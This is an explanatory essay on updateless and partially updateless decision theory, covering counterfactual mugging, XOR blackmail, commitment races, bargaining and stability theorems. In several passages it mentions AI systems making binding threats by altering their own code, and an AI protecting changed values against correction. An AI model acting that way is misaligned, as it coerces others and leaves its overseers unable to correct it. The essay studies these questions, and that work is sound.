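Eliezer Yudkowsky objected to the idea that an updateless agent fears information. In his view, such an agent can learn anything and then respond as its earlier self would have wanted. It would have a reason to stay ignorant only if someone made themselves worse off to punish it for knowing something. Soto agreed that an updateless agent can learn and use facts. He worries that it must decide from its prior which acts will depend on which facts. It may decide this badly, and two agents with different priors may decide in ways that conflict.

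A precommitment removes the trade-off in situations the agent can foresee. Suppose the agent expects Omega to play its usual game with a digit of pi, asking for $100 if the digit is odd. It also expects a quiz-show host to offer $1,000 for correctly saying whether the same digit is odd or even. If it never computes the digit, it can pay Omega and guess for the host, for an expected $4,950 + $500 = $5,450. If it computes the digit without committing first, it gets $1,000 from the host and nothing from Omega. If it commits to paying Omega and then computes the digit, it can expect $4,950 + $1,000 = $5,950.

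Soto uses a similar quiz-show example and replies that agents rarely know which situations they will face. One of his readers suggested that an agent update on the results of computations but not on observations, so that it never has a reason to avoid thinking. The reader proposed that the agent could use precommitments for the occasional counterfactual mugging that depends on a mathematical fact. Soto doubts there is a sharp line between computing a fact and observing it. He also points out that the agent would have to choose those precommitments before it had thought much.

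### XOR blackmail

The commitment to pay Omega requires the agent to give up money. EDT agents sometimes also need a commitment in order to keep their money, as Soares and Fallenstein's stock-trading system did. XOR ("exclusive or") blackmail is another such case. A homeowner has heard a rumour that termites have done $1,000,000 of damage to her house. An honest and accurate predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and drafts a letter asking her for $1,000. He sends it only if either there are no termites and she will pay on receiving it, or there are termites and she won't pay. The letter explains all this.

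As in the stock-trading case, an EDT agent pays on receiving the letter, because paying means that there are no termites, and a CDT agent refuses. If the probability of termites is 1%, a policy of paying has an expected cost of

0.01 × $1,000,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $10,990,

while a policy of refusing costs $10,000. Her policy affects only when the letter comes. If she would pay, it comes when the house is sound, and if she would refuse, it comes when the house is infested. Before any letter arrives, an EDT agent would therefore give up to $990 for a way to commit to refusing.

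This commitment works under weaker conditions than the one to pay Omega. If the predictor fails to notice the commitment and writes to the owner of a sound house, she still refuses and keeps her $1,000. She only has to make the commitment before she learns that the letter has come, and then keep it.

DiGiovanni accepts EDT's verdict in *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*. If the predictor is perfect, it is logically impossible for an agent to receive the letter, refuse and turn out to have no termites. He adds that EDT agents are free to commit in advance to refusing.

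### What a list of commitments leaves out

An agent can commit in advance only for kinds of situation it has thought of. Nesov's agent first heard of the game when Omega asked for the money, so it had made no commitment to pay and would refuse. Commitments also don't help a CDT agent with predictions that others have already made, like the early predictor's. And a commitment comes too late for an agent already in the situation. Once the homeowner has read the letter, paying looks $999,000 better than refusing under EDT, so she would not now choose to bind herself to refuse.

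DiGiovanni doesn't regard all of these as failures, since he thinks an agent "born into" Nesov's problem shouldn't pay. In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, he also questions whether agents who take one box on principle will end up richer than CDT agents, since CDT agents can commit to taking one box in the cases they expect. He also thinks real cases are rarer than people suppose. For example, a job candidate who resolves to be bold will impress the interviewer with a confident manner, but the resolution causes that manner, so a CDT agent has every reason to make it.

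Someone might answer that agents who follow functional decision theory don't have to foresee a case, because they can cooperate on the spot. DiGiovanni considers such an agent, Bob, who meets another agent, Alice. Either Bob adopted the theory earlier, which was itself a commitment, or he is adopting it now and needs a further reason to believe that his decision and Alice's are linked. This is a good reply on behalf of CDT, but it favours general commitments over lists of specific ones, because a general theory that Bob adopted last year also covers cases he had not foreseen.

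### One commitment for everything

A proposal called commitment theory takes up this idea. It starts with a blackmailer who knows something embarrassing about the agent. A failed threat would leave him slightly worse off, so he will demand $100 only if he predicts that the agent will pay. Everyone agrees that the agent should commit to refusing if it can. Since other such situations may arise, the agent should commit now, once and for all, to doing whatever it would have been good to have committed to. The proposal calls this the "great commitment" and claims that making it is good by definition.

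An agent that keeps the great commitment is supposed to act as functional decision theory recommends, even when that means taking the box with the bomb. But nobody has to call such acts rational. Decision theory is still the study of which choices are rational, while commitment theory is the study of how people should make their future selves depart from those choices.

Whether the great commitment is good by definition depends on which of the agent's beliefs are used to judge it. As with any policy adopted at a chosen date, an agent that already knows a coin landed tails expects only to lose by promising to pay on it. If the agent's beliefs when it commits are what count, it has an excellent reason to make the commitment, but it will still refuse to pay Omega on that coin. If its beliefs from before it learned the result are what count, it will pay, but it had no reason to promise that when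 it committed. So claiming that the commitment is both good by definition and as broad as full updatelessness assumes the gap away.

Even if current beliefs count, the great commitment is better than a list in that it covers games the agent has never heard of, provided the agent doesn't yet know how they turned out. If the agent follows EDT, the commitment also covers predictions made before it. For CDT agents, the proposal's answer is that nobody has been predicting people accurately enough for earlier predictions to matter. That may be true of humans, but it doesn't help an AI system whose code others have already read.

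The agent also has to keep the commitment. The proposal's evidence that people can bind themselves by deciding to is the example of resolving at night to get up early. This example is weak because people often go back to sleep, and even according to the proposal, only experience could show whether anyone would keep the commitment in front of a bomb. The commitment also doesn't spare the agent any calculation, since the agent still has to estimate r when a stranger asks for $100.

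### Races to commit

The proposal urges everyone to make the great commitment as soon as possible. In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) argues that such haste could end in disaster. He considers agents that choose only by expected consequences and don't care how their options came about. These agents give in to credible threats and make threats whenever they expect others to give in, so each wants to commit before the others do.

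Suppose both drivers in Chicken have Alice's payoffs. If a driver commits to daring, she gets 0 if the other hasn't yet committed, because he will learn of it and swerve. She gets −10 if he has already committed too. If she waits, she expects him to commit and leave her with −1. Committing is therefore better if she thinks the probability that he has already committed is below 10%. If each driver thinks there is a 5% chance that the other has already committed, both commit and they crash.

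Both drivers would do better to think for longer, but while one is thinking the other may commit. Thinking can also be a disadvantage, because a driver who works out that the other has committed will then swerve. Kokotajlo therefore says that coming "first" depends on which commitments an agent has learned of when it makes its own, rather than on clock time.

Agents may even fight over what is fair. In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems each commit to punishing anyone who bullies them, but they disagree about what counts as bullying. The first uses Nash's bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the gains. The second uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each party the same fraction of the most it could have got. Suppose they are dividing $100 and the first has no use for more than $50. Nash's solution gives them $50 each, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives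 the first $33.33 and the second $66.67. The first therefore demands $50 and the second demands $66.67, for a total of $116.67, and each regards the other as a bully.

Kokotajlo considers the objection that people seldom get into such fights. He replies that an AI system could make a devastating commitment by altering its code, and could convince others that the commitment was real more easily than a person could. He isn't certain that the problem is large. But when he first heard of updatelessness, he resolved to be updateless from then on, and he is now glad that he had no way to bind himself to it.

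Updatelessness does not prevent these races. DiGiovanni points out that two updateless agents may each avoid responding to the other's demand so as not to lose bargaining power. They are then like two drivers in a game of Chicken who must choose without seeing each other, and each will drive straight if its prior makes the other likely enough to swerve.

### Commitments with conditions

Some proposed remedies make an agent's commitment depend on what others do. For example, even CDT agents can cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma if programs that can read each other play for them. Each agent submits a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and otherwise defects. This works because both agents prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. DiGiovanni stresses that bargaining is harder because the parties want different outcomes.

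Suppose Alice commits to daring unless she learns that the other driver has already committed to it. She will avoid some crashes, but anyone who commits unconditionally and shows her the commitment gets 0 and leaves her with −1. The race then continues among those who commit unconditionally.

She could try to remove the incentive to bully instead. If the drivers toss a coin to decide who swerves, each gets −0.5 on average. Alice could commit to accepting this arrangement, and to daring with 6% probability against anyone who rejects it and commits to daring. A bully then expects −0.6, which is worse than the coin toss. But if Alice meets a driver who has committed to daring anyway, she expects −1.54, whereas she would have got −1 by swerving.

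DiGiovanni argues that a policy of punishing unfair demands solves the problem only under doubtful assumptions. One is that nearly everyone adopts the policy and agrees on what is fair. Another is that the other party chooses its policy in response to Alice's. But Alice has deliberately made her own policy independent of others' demands, and they may do the same.

Limiting the damage from incompatible commitments may be easier than preventing them. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), from the Center on Long-Term Risk, concerns arrangements that leave every party better off if all of them take part. For example, the drivers could agree to replace any crash with a fine worth −2 to each, which helps whenever both have committed to daring. But if they take the lower penalty into account when they commit, committing beats waiting whenever the probability that the other driver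 has committed is below 50%, instead of below 10%, so more drivers will dare.

DiGiovanni sees a similar difficulty in Yudkowsky's proposal that parties with incompatible demands make repeated concessions until they reach a deal that is wasteful but better than fighting. A party that expects its opponent to back down anyway may refuse to join, because the opponent would demand more once fighting was ruled out. The opponent could promise not to, but it would then have to prove that it is demanding no more than it would have without the arrangement, which is hard to verify.

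Another protocol gives everyone a compulsory delay before any commitment becomes binding. At the end, each party confirms or withdraws, and can base that choice on what others have already decided. But the parties may then race over those decisions. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) at first offered a simpler remedy, that an artificial superintelligence (ASI) should not simulate the other party until it has committed. Its author later found a possibly fatal flaw in the argument. The paper still claims that its proposed solution can stop a small overlap between commitments, such as the $16.67 in the bargaining example, from leading to disaster.

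### Updating without managing the news

The risks of committing early are a reason to commit rarely, but how often an agent needs to commit depends on its updating theory. Jesse Clifton, who developed open-minded updatelessness with Macé and Kollin, sees no obvious problem with how an updating EDT agent behaves in the calculator bet, and thinks this behaviour is certainly not clearly worse than maximising expected utility under the prior. He instead faults EDT for choosing acts for the good news they would bring, and gives XOR blackmail as an arguable example.

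He suggests considering theories such as functional decision theory, which compare what would happen under different choices, but with an agent that updates as usual. The table shows when an agent would have to precommit under each theory to get the best result according to its prior.

| Case | CDT | EDT | Functional decision theory with updating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | before the prediction | no need | no need |
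| XOR blackmail | no need | before learning of the letter | no need |
| Transparent boxes | before the prediction | before seeing the million | before seeing the million |
| Counterfactual mugging | before the prediction and before learning the result | before learning the result | before learning the result |

The kind of agent Clifton suggests would need the fewest commitments, but it would still refuse to pay Omega if it learned how the coin landed before it thought of committing to pay.

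Clifton is also sympathetic to the principle that people should maximise their own best estimate of an ideal agent's expected utilities. If the ideal agent is updateless, this means people should do what they estimate is best under its prior, including when they decide how long to think. He grants that it is very unclear how to form such an estimate, but says the same of estimates about an ideal agent that updates.

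## Whether partial updatelessness is principled or ad hoc

An agent that updates on everything and makes a few precommitments needs no theory of which facts to ignore. The other schemes specify in advance which facts the agent ignores, which raises the question of whether there is a principled reason for that choice or whether it was made because it gives the desired answers in cases like Newcomb's problem and counterfactual mugging.

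The best reason to accept a theory would be independent of the test cases. Meacham defends cohesive decision theory by its verdicts and offers no such reason. The proposal to judge policies by what a predictor knew is better supported, because it rests on the idea that predictors respond only to what they can foresee, which should also hold for predictors nobody has invented yet.

A principled scheme should also give the same verdict however one describes the agent's information. But when Beauty ignores only her own location, the colour of a slip of paper changes her odds on an unrelated coin toss. Similarly, an agent that bargains between hypotheses pays Omega if it treats "the coin is fair" as one hypothesis, but refuses if it treats heads and tails as separate hypotheses.

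Finally, the agent should keep endorsing the scheme. If it would pay to stop itself from following its own rule next month, the rule seems wrong. Ordinary updating fails this test, because an updating agent that expects a counterfactual mugging wants to bind itself in advance to paying. Some supporters of updatelessness think every partial scheme fails in the same way.

### The stability argument

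Consider an agent that will update on some fact when it learns it. The argument has four premises:

1. Before it learns the fact, the agent judges policies by probabilities that leave the fact open, and it trusts these probabilities.
2. It can foresee that it may learn the fact.
3. It can work out at no cost which policy is best.
4. If the best policy differs from what it will do after updating, it has a reason to bind itself.

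In counterfactual mugging, the agent foresees that it will refuse to pay after tails, so it would give up to $4,950 to bind itself in a way Omega could detect. Partial schemes reduce this amount but don't eliminate it. In the games with the gold and silver coins, an agent that ignores the gold result but will update on the silver one would pay up to $100 to ignore both. This is supposed to show that only complete updatelessness is stable.

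That is too strong even if all four premises are true. Updating on the weather in Lisbon gives the agent no reason to bind itself, because the weather doesn't separate linked branches. An agent that already knows the coin landed tails also doesn't want to bind itself to pay. If it adopts a policy at t0 and from then on judges by what it knew at t0, it may never want to bind itself again, even though its K is far from empty. The argument shows that K should stop growing, at least where the new facts separate linked branches. This counts against updating after a delay, but not against learning a great deal before committing.

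DiGiovanni, who judges a choice only from the perspective of the agent making it, rejects the demand for stability altogether. In his view, an agent that wants to bind its later self has a practical problem, but its decision theory may still be sound. *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* takes consistency more seriously as a standard for rational agents, but suggests that it can conflict with learning at the extremes.

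### Trusting the prior

In *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, Demski has an imaginary critic argue that an agent cannot help trusting its prior, since that is the most accurate description of reality it can give. The critic cites Ben Levinstein's *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*. Rating possible beliefs by how useful an agent expects them to be for later decisions tends to produce a proper scoring rule, under which the agent expects its own beliefs to score best, whether its prior is good or bad. For example, if the penalty for a belief is the square of its distance from the truth, an agent that gives heads a probability of 0.5 expects a penalty of 0.25 for that belief and 0.29 for a belief of 0.7.

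Epistemologists face a similar problem. Some try to derive the norms of rational belief from the effective pursuit of accuracy. In *A modesty proposal*, Carr (2019) argues that these attempts have serious trouble allowing an ideally rational agent to be unsure which priors are rational.

Demski replies that an agent only has to rate its own beliefs above alternatives it can write out in full. Alice can think that Bob's probability for heads is better than hers without knowing what it is, perhaps because he has seen the coin. In that case, she expects a squared penalty of 0 for his belief and 0.25 for her own. She can trust her own later beliefs for the same reason.

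This alone doesn't defeat the stability argument. An agent that expects to know more after the toss still has the same reason to commit beforehand to paying. But Demski also points out that an agent can plan for all its possible later beliefs only if its present beliefs have room for them. If the later beliefs are as large as the present ones, or larger, they may not fit. The agent may then want its later self to adopt better beliefs without having planned a response to each possibility.

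Demski accepts that if you trust the prior, updatelessness is best wherever updating is best, and in some other cases too. But the puzzle cases make this look more important than it is, because whoever sets up a decision problem stipulates that the agent's prior describes it correctly. A broad prior might even lead an updateless agent to give up being updateless, and Demski expects such an agent to modify itself because of its ignorance. For example, it might give a probability of one in a thousand to a world where agents that abandon their decision rule get $10 million. That possibility gives abandoning the rule an expected value of $10,000, more than twice what the agent expects from Omega's game.

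### Foreseeing facts and comparing policies

Awareness growth shows that an agent can't commit in advance to disregarding a particular fact it has never thought of. It can resolve in general to disregard everything it learns from now on when it compares policies. But it then has to judge that resolution without knowing which facts it will cover, and some of them might have corrected a serious mistake.

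Comparing policies also takes time and computing power. Suppose an agent expects to learn 1,000 facts, each with a 1% chance of mattering in a game like Omega's, and checking whether a fact matters costs $60. A check gains $49.50 on average, which is less than it costs, so the agent does better to skip the checks and update. It could also avoid the checks by making a general resolution, but then at every later choice it would have to consider branches that it knows did not happen. Demski suggests that moving to a new set of beliefs can take less computation than treating those beliefs as one more observation and considering how every possible policy would respond to it. Such an agent can trust its prior completely and still let itself update, though it knows that updating will occasionally cost it $4,950.

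### What *Understanding Trust* proves

*Understanding Trust* contains several of the stability theorems that Demski's essay had described as missing, though Demski and colleagues call them mathematical sketches. In the paper, a property *tiles* if an agent that has it isn't motivated to change it, so that it repeats over time as a tile repeats across a floor.

Their simplest theorem is about an agent that picks its whole policy at once by the updateless rule. They assume *policy fairness*, meaning that a policy's value depends only on the outward behaviour it leads to. For any policy that includes rewriting oneself, another policy produces the same behaviour without the rewriting. Under this second policy, the agent pretends to rewrite itself and later chooses to do what the rewriting would have made it do. Policy fairness implies that the two policies are equally good, so the agent never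 strictly prefers to rewrite itself.

Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying, because an agent that settles everything in one calculation has no later decisions to trust. A realistic agent has to do some new thinking when it faces a situation, and its earlier self can't predict the conclusion.

The proof also covers many agents that are not completely updateless. It works for any probabilities, including ones based on everything the agent knew at t0, as long as the agent uses the same probabilities in every situation. A fixed K is therefore enough for this kind of stability.

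The other theorems are about agents that choose one entry of the policy at a time. These agents can fail to coordinate with themselves. Suppose someone asks such an agent to press a red or a green button, wipes its memory, tells it that this is the second try, and asks again. The agent gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks the probability that its other self pressed red is above two thirds, it presses red as well. Such an agent has a reason to turn itself into one that chooses whole policies.

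One theorem excludes such traps by assuming that whenever a policy is at least as good as the agent's own, the agent also rates each act in it at least as highly as its own act. Demski and colleagues think that this assumption does too much of the work. Their main theorem lets the agent reason about a later choice while knowing only how it will make that choice. It has five assumptions:

- Each act of self-modification changes exactly one other entry of the policy, and can't force further modifications.
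- Rewriting an entry is worth exactly as much as pretending to rewrite it and later choosing the same act freely.
- The agent knows the rule by which it will choose.
- The later act that looks best on its own also looks best in combination with the best earlier act.
- The agent expects the result of its later choice to be at least as good as if it already knew which act was best.

Demski and colleagues call the last assumption rather strong. They compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. In an appendix they reach the same conclusion from slightly different versions of the last two assumptions.

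The assumption that rewriting is worth as much as choosing freely can also be doubted. Finnveden's *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?* argues that a son of EDT tries to benefit agents whose choices correlated with its parent's when the parent modified itself. It won't cooperate with agents merely because its own choices now correlate with theirs. In a comment on Demski's essay, Finnveden extends this to updateless EDT. A person deciding how to program an AI probably chooses much as other people and other evolved species would, while a superintelligence facing the same question a thousand years later probably chooses as other superintelligences would. The programmer gains nothing from those later correlations, and so has a reason to fix the AI's choice now.

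Demski agreed that a proof of stability has to exclude this case by assumption. He compared the assumption to the requirement that an agent's rewards depend on its policy and not on how it computes that policy. He regards such theorems as sanity checks on a decision theory. Finnveden replied that it was a big assumption, which he wouldn't generally make for practical purposes. Even with this assumption, the theorems don't show whether a prior deserves trust, since the agent uses the same prior to judge both the original policy and the modified one.

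### Doubt about which prior is correct

An agent's reasons to doubt its prior might justify a partial scheme. Demski describes an AI that can find out which of two candidates is the human prior. Suppose the first candidate rules out Lizard World, while the second gives it an even chance, and that in Lizard World the AI receives $100,000 if it would refuse to pay Omega on Earth. An AI that gives the candidates equal weight and never revises those weights expects $3,712.50 from paying and $25,000 from refusing. It therefore refuses even after learning that the first candidate is the human prior, although under that prior refusing gives up an expected $4,950. An AI that updates on which candidate is the human prior would pay after learning this.

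This AI updates on evidence about which prior people have or should have, but not on the result of Omega's coin. Meacham's second version of cohesive decision theory works the same way, since it weights candidate priors by the agent's current credences in them. An agent that follows it pays once it is about 91% sure of the first candidate. The broader form of open-minded updatelessness, which lets agents revise a prior even when they haven't thought of a new possibility, also fits this pattern.

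Doubt about the prior is an independent reason for a partial scheme, but it requires a standard for priors other than accuracy. Once a coin has landed tails, the most accurate probability for tails is 1, and an agent that adopted it would have updated. Demski suggests a standard based on frequencies. He calls a toss fair if he can naturally see it as part of a sequence where about half the results are heads and he can find no other pattern to exploit. A single tails doesn't discredit the prior, but 999 tails in 1,000 tosses would. Similar reasoning may explain why he finds a mugging over an early digit of pi less compelling than one over a later digit. But the agent still has to decide which sequence a toss belongs to. Omega's coins may land heads at a different frequency from coins in general, so the verdict could again depend on how the toss is described.

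Soto objects that an agent can't tell in advance which updates are safe, including updates on which beliefs to endorse. Suppose an AI has two candidates for the human prior. Omega asks it for $100 if the first is correct, and pays it $10,000 if the second is correct and the AI would have paid in the first case. Before the AI knows which is correct, it has a reason to bind itself to pay. Once it has updated, it refuses, so the choice of prior creates the same instability as the coin flip.

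Demski is willing to assume such cases away when he wants clean results. He also thinks an agent can take some of Omega's offers and refuse others, to get part of the benefit of each approach. In a small bargaining model, an agent has $500 and Omega will visit five times on the usual terms. The agent maximises the product of its final wealth after heads and after tails. Paying once gives $10,500 × $400 = 4.2 million, paying twice gives $20,500 × $300 = 6.15 million, and paying three times gives $30,500 × $200 = 6.1 million, so the agent pays twice. Soto replied that for any single offer the agent must still either update or not.

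### Limited reasoning

An agent has a reason to update on facts that it lacks the computing power to check for links. Demski worries, however, that this leaves full updatelessness as the ideal, with updating as a way to approximate it using less computation. That seems right for problems about coins and boxes.

The case for updating is stronger for an agent's early beliefs about mathematics. *Logical induction*, which Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, is a method for assigning probabilities to statements not yet proved or refuted. The probabilities improve as the method runs, but the first ones can be almost anything. Demski and colleagues call this kind of prior "terrible" and question whether an agent should do what it would have committed to from it.

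The simplest remedy, proposed by one of Soto's readers, is to update on calculations but not on observations. The agent then pays if Omega tosses a coin, but refuses if Omega uses a digit of pi that the agent has computed. Demski and colleagues want a more discriminating rule, which they illustrate with a biased coin. Omega asks for $10 on heads and may pay $100 on tails. The agent starts out thinking every bias equally likely, and Omega shows it some demonstration tosses before the one that counts.

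Suppose that on tails Omega considers only what the agent would have done after the demonstration it actually saw. The best policy is then to estimate the bias and pay if the probability of heads is below 10/11. The agent is indifferent after nine heads in nine demonstration tosses and refuses after ten in ten. If Omega instead pays on tails with a probability equal to the agent's chance of paying, averaged over all possible demonstrations, the agent should pay regardless of what it saw, as if the coin were fair.

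In both versions, an updateless agent uses the demonstration exactly when Omega does. Judging policies by what the predictor knew gives the same answers, so it may be a good shortcut for an agent that can't compare every policy.

Demski and colleagues hope that a limited agent could likewise act as if it had updated on its calculations whenever that is an advantage. They don't yet know how to do this. An agent can list the possible results of a coin toss beforehand, but a long calculation changes the whole state of its beliefs. In logical induction, a full description of that state is far larger than any statement to which the agent currently gives a probability. Their proposals for solving this problem are conjectures.

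Limited computing power does not justify refusing to pay in an ordinary counterfactual mugging, because an agent that understands the game can compare the policies of paying and refusing with one line of arithmetic.

### Caring about the actual branch

Perhaps people refuse to pay because of what they care about. *Indexical values* are values that refer to one's own position, such as wanting things to go well for *me*. Wei Dai writes in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023) that updateless decision theory copes with these values only by assuming that agents don't have them. In an earlier post, *Where do selfish values come from?*, he describes three ways to design a selfish agent:

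- Its utility depends on its own perceptions.
- Its utility is fixed when someone creates it, and includes a detailed description of the agent.
- It starts out caring about everyone, and with each observation it stops caring about anyone who hasn't made the same observation.

An agent that values its own perceptions refuses to pay Omega, and so does one that narrows its concern as it learns, but neither kind is stable. An agent with a built-in description of itself can be stable, but people aren't born with one. Dai thinks it plausible that we are, or once were, one of the two unstable kinds.

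An agent with indexical values would update on every fact that separates it from the possible selves who would have got the prize. Where only its own money is at stake, it would then behave like an ordinary updating agent. If it also had unselfish values that don't change as it learns, it would refuse Omega's offer when the money was its own, but accept if both the $100 and the $10,000 belonged to a charity. None of the proposed ways of choosing K works like this, because none makes K depend on who gets the money.

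The agent might also care a little about branches where it would have seen something else. If it gives them a weight of w, compared with 1 for the actual branch, paying is worth

0.5 × w × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100,

which is positive when w is above 1%. If the prize is only $101, w has to be above 99%. A weight of 0 gives the updating agent's verdict and a weight of 1 the updateless one. This allows for degrees of concern, whereas a fact is either in K or left out.

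But selfishness explains only part of people's reluctance to pay. Someone who gives most of their income away might still hesitate to hand Omega $100 meant for a hospital. In a discussion of *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, DiGiovanni says that he doesn't care about counterfactual worlds when the real one has its own problems to fix. He is preferring the actual world to possible ones, regardless of who benefits. If someone refuses because of this preference, refusing is no more ad hoc than acting on any other preference, but it also gives no reason to criticize an agent that cares about all branches equally.

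Indexical values don't make the agent stable either. Suppose an egoist is about to be copied, and one copy will choose between 1 unit of pleasure for itself and 2 units for the other copy. Before the copying, the egoist wants that copy to choose the 2 units, but afterward the copy chooses the 1. Dai considers three responses. The egoist could freeze its present values, which resembles commitment at t0. It could rewind them to before its first observation, which resembles judging policies with an empty K, but then it would no longer be selfish. Or it could leave its values free to change and remain an ordinary updating agent. Dai doesn't know which is right.

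### Being correct, worth building and likely to spread

Arguments about stability often conflate three questions: whether it is rational to pay Omega, whether there is good reason to build a machine that pays, and whether agents will in fact become updateless. Someone could think it irrational to pay and still have good reason to build a machine that does.

Stability by an agent's own standards is weak evidence that its decision theory is correct, especially for people. Dai points out that an AI would judge its decision theory by that same theory, while people judge theirs by something less definite that he calls "normativity" or "philosophy". A person can decide that a change in their values was a mistake and try to undo it, but an AI whose values had changed in the same way would protect the new ones.

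The builder of an AI has more practical reasons to want stability, since a safeguard is of little use if the system would choose to remove it. Soares and Fallenstein study decision theory because they think it is necessary for aligning very capable AI systems with human interests, and they want an idealised procedure that such systems could approximate. According to LessWrong, a general AI must also analyse its own behaviour and that of any successor it builds.

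But an agent that preserves a safeguard may also preserve a bad prior. Demski and colleagues therefore also want the AI to trust people, so that it is content to let them modify it. Demski's imaginary critic says that builders should give an AI exactly their own prior, because with a broader one it would make sacrifices for worlds they don't believe in, and with one that already contained too much knowledge it would turn down trades they would want it to make. But builders don't know exactly what their own prior is. Indexical values don't guide them either, since Dai thinks building selfish AIs would probably be a bad idea, even if selfishness justifies people in refusing Omega.

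Competition could favour either kind of agent. An updating agent gives in to threats and may lose much of what it has, while an updateless agent relies heavily on its prior and could be ruined if the prior is wrong. Agents that cooperate because their choices correlate are also open to free riders. Suppose that 90% of a population cooperates for this reason in one-off prisoner's dilemmas, that the other 10% are CDT agents, and that nobody can tell who is who. If the payoffs are 2 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, 3 for defecting alone and 0 for cooperating alone, the cooperators average 1.8 and the CDT agents 2.8, so the CDT agents have no incentive to change.

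Dai nevertheless expects most agents to end up updateless, because agents that foresee a conflict with their later selves will change themselves and pass the change on. He tells DiGiovanni he finds it strange that updating could be philosophically correct if almost nobody will do it. DiGiovanni answers that those agents won't update because their predecessors bound them not to. No predecessor has bound him, so he isn't surprised that what is best for him differs from what most of them do.
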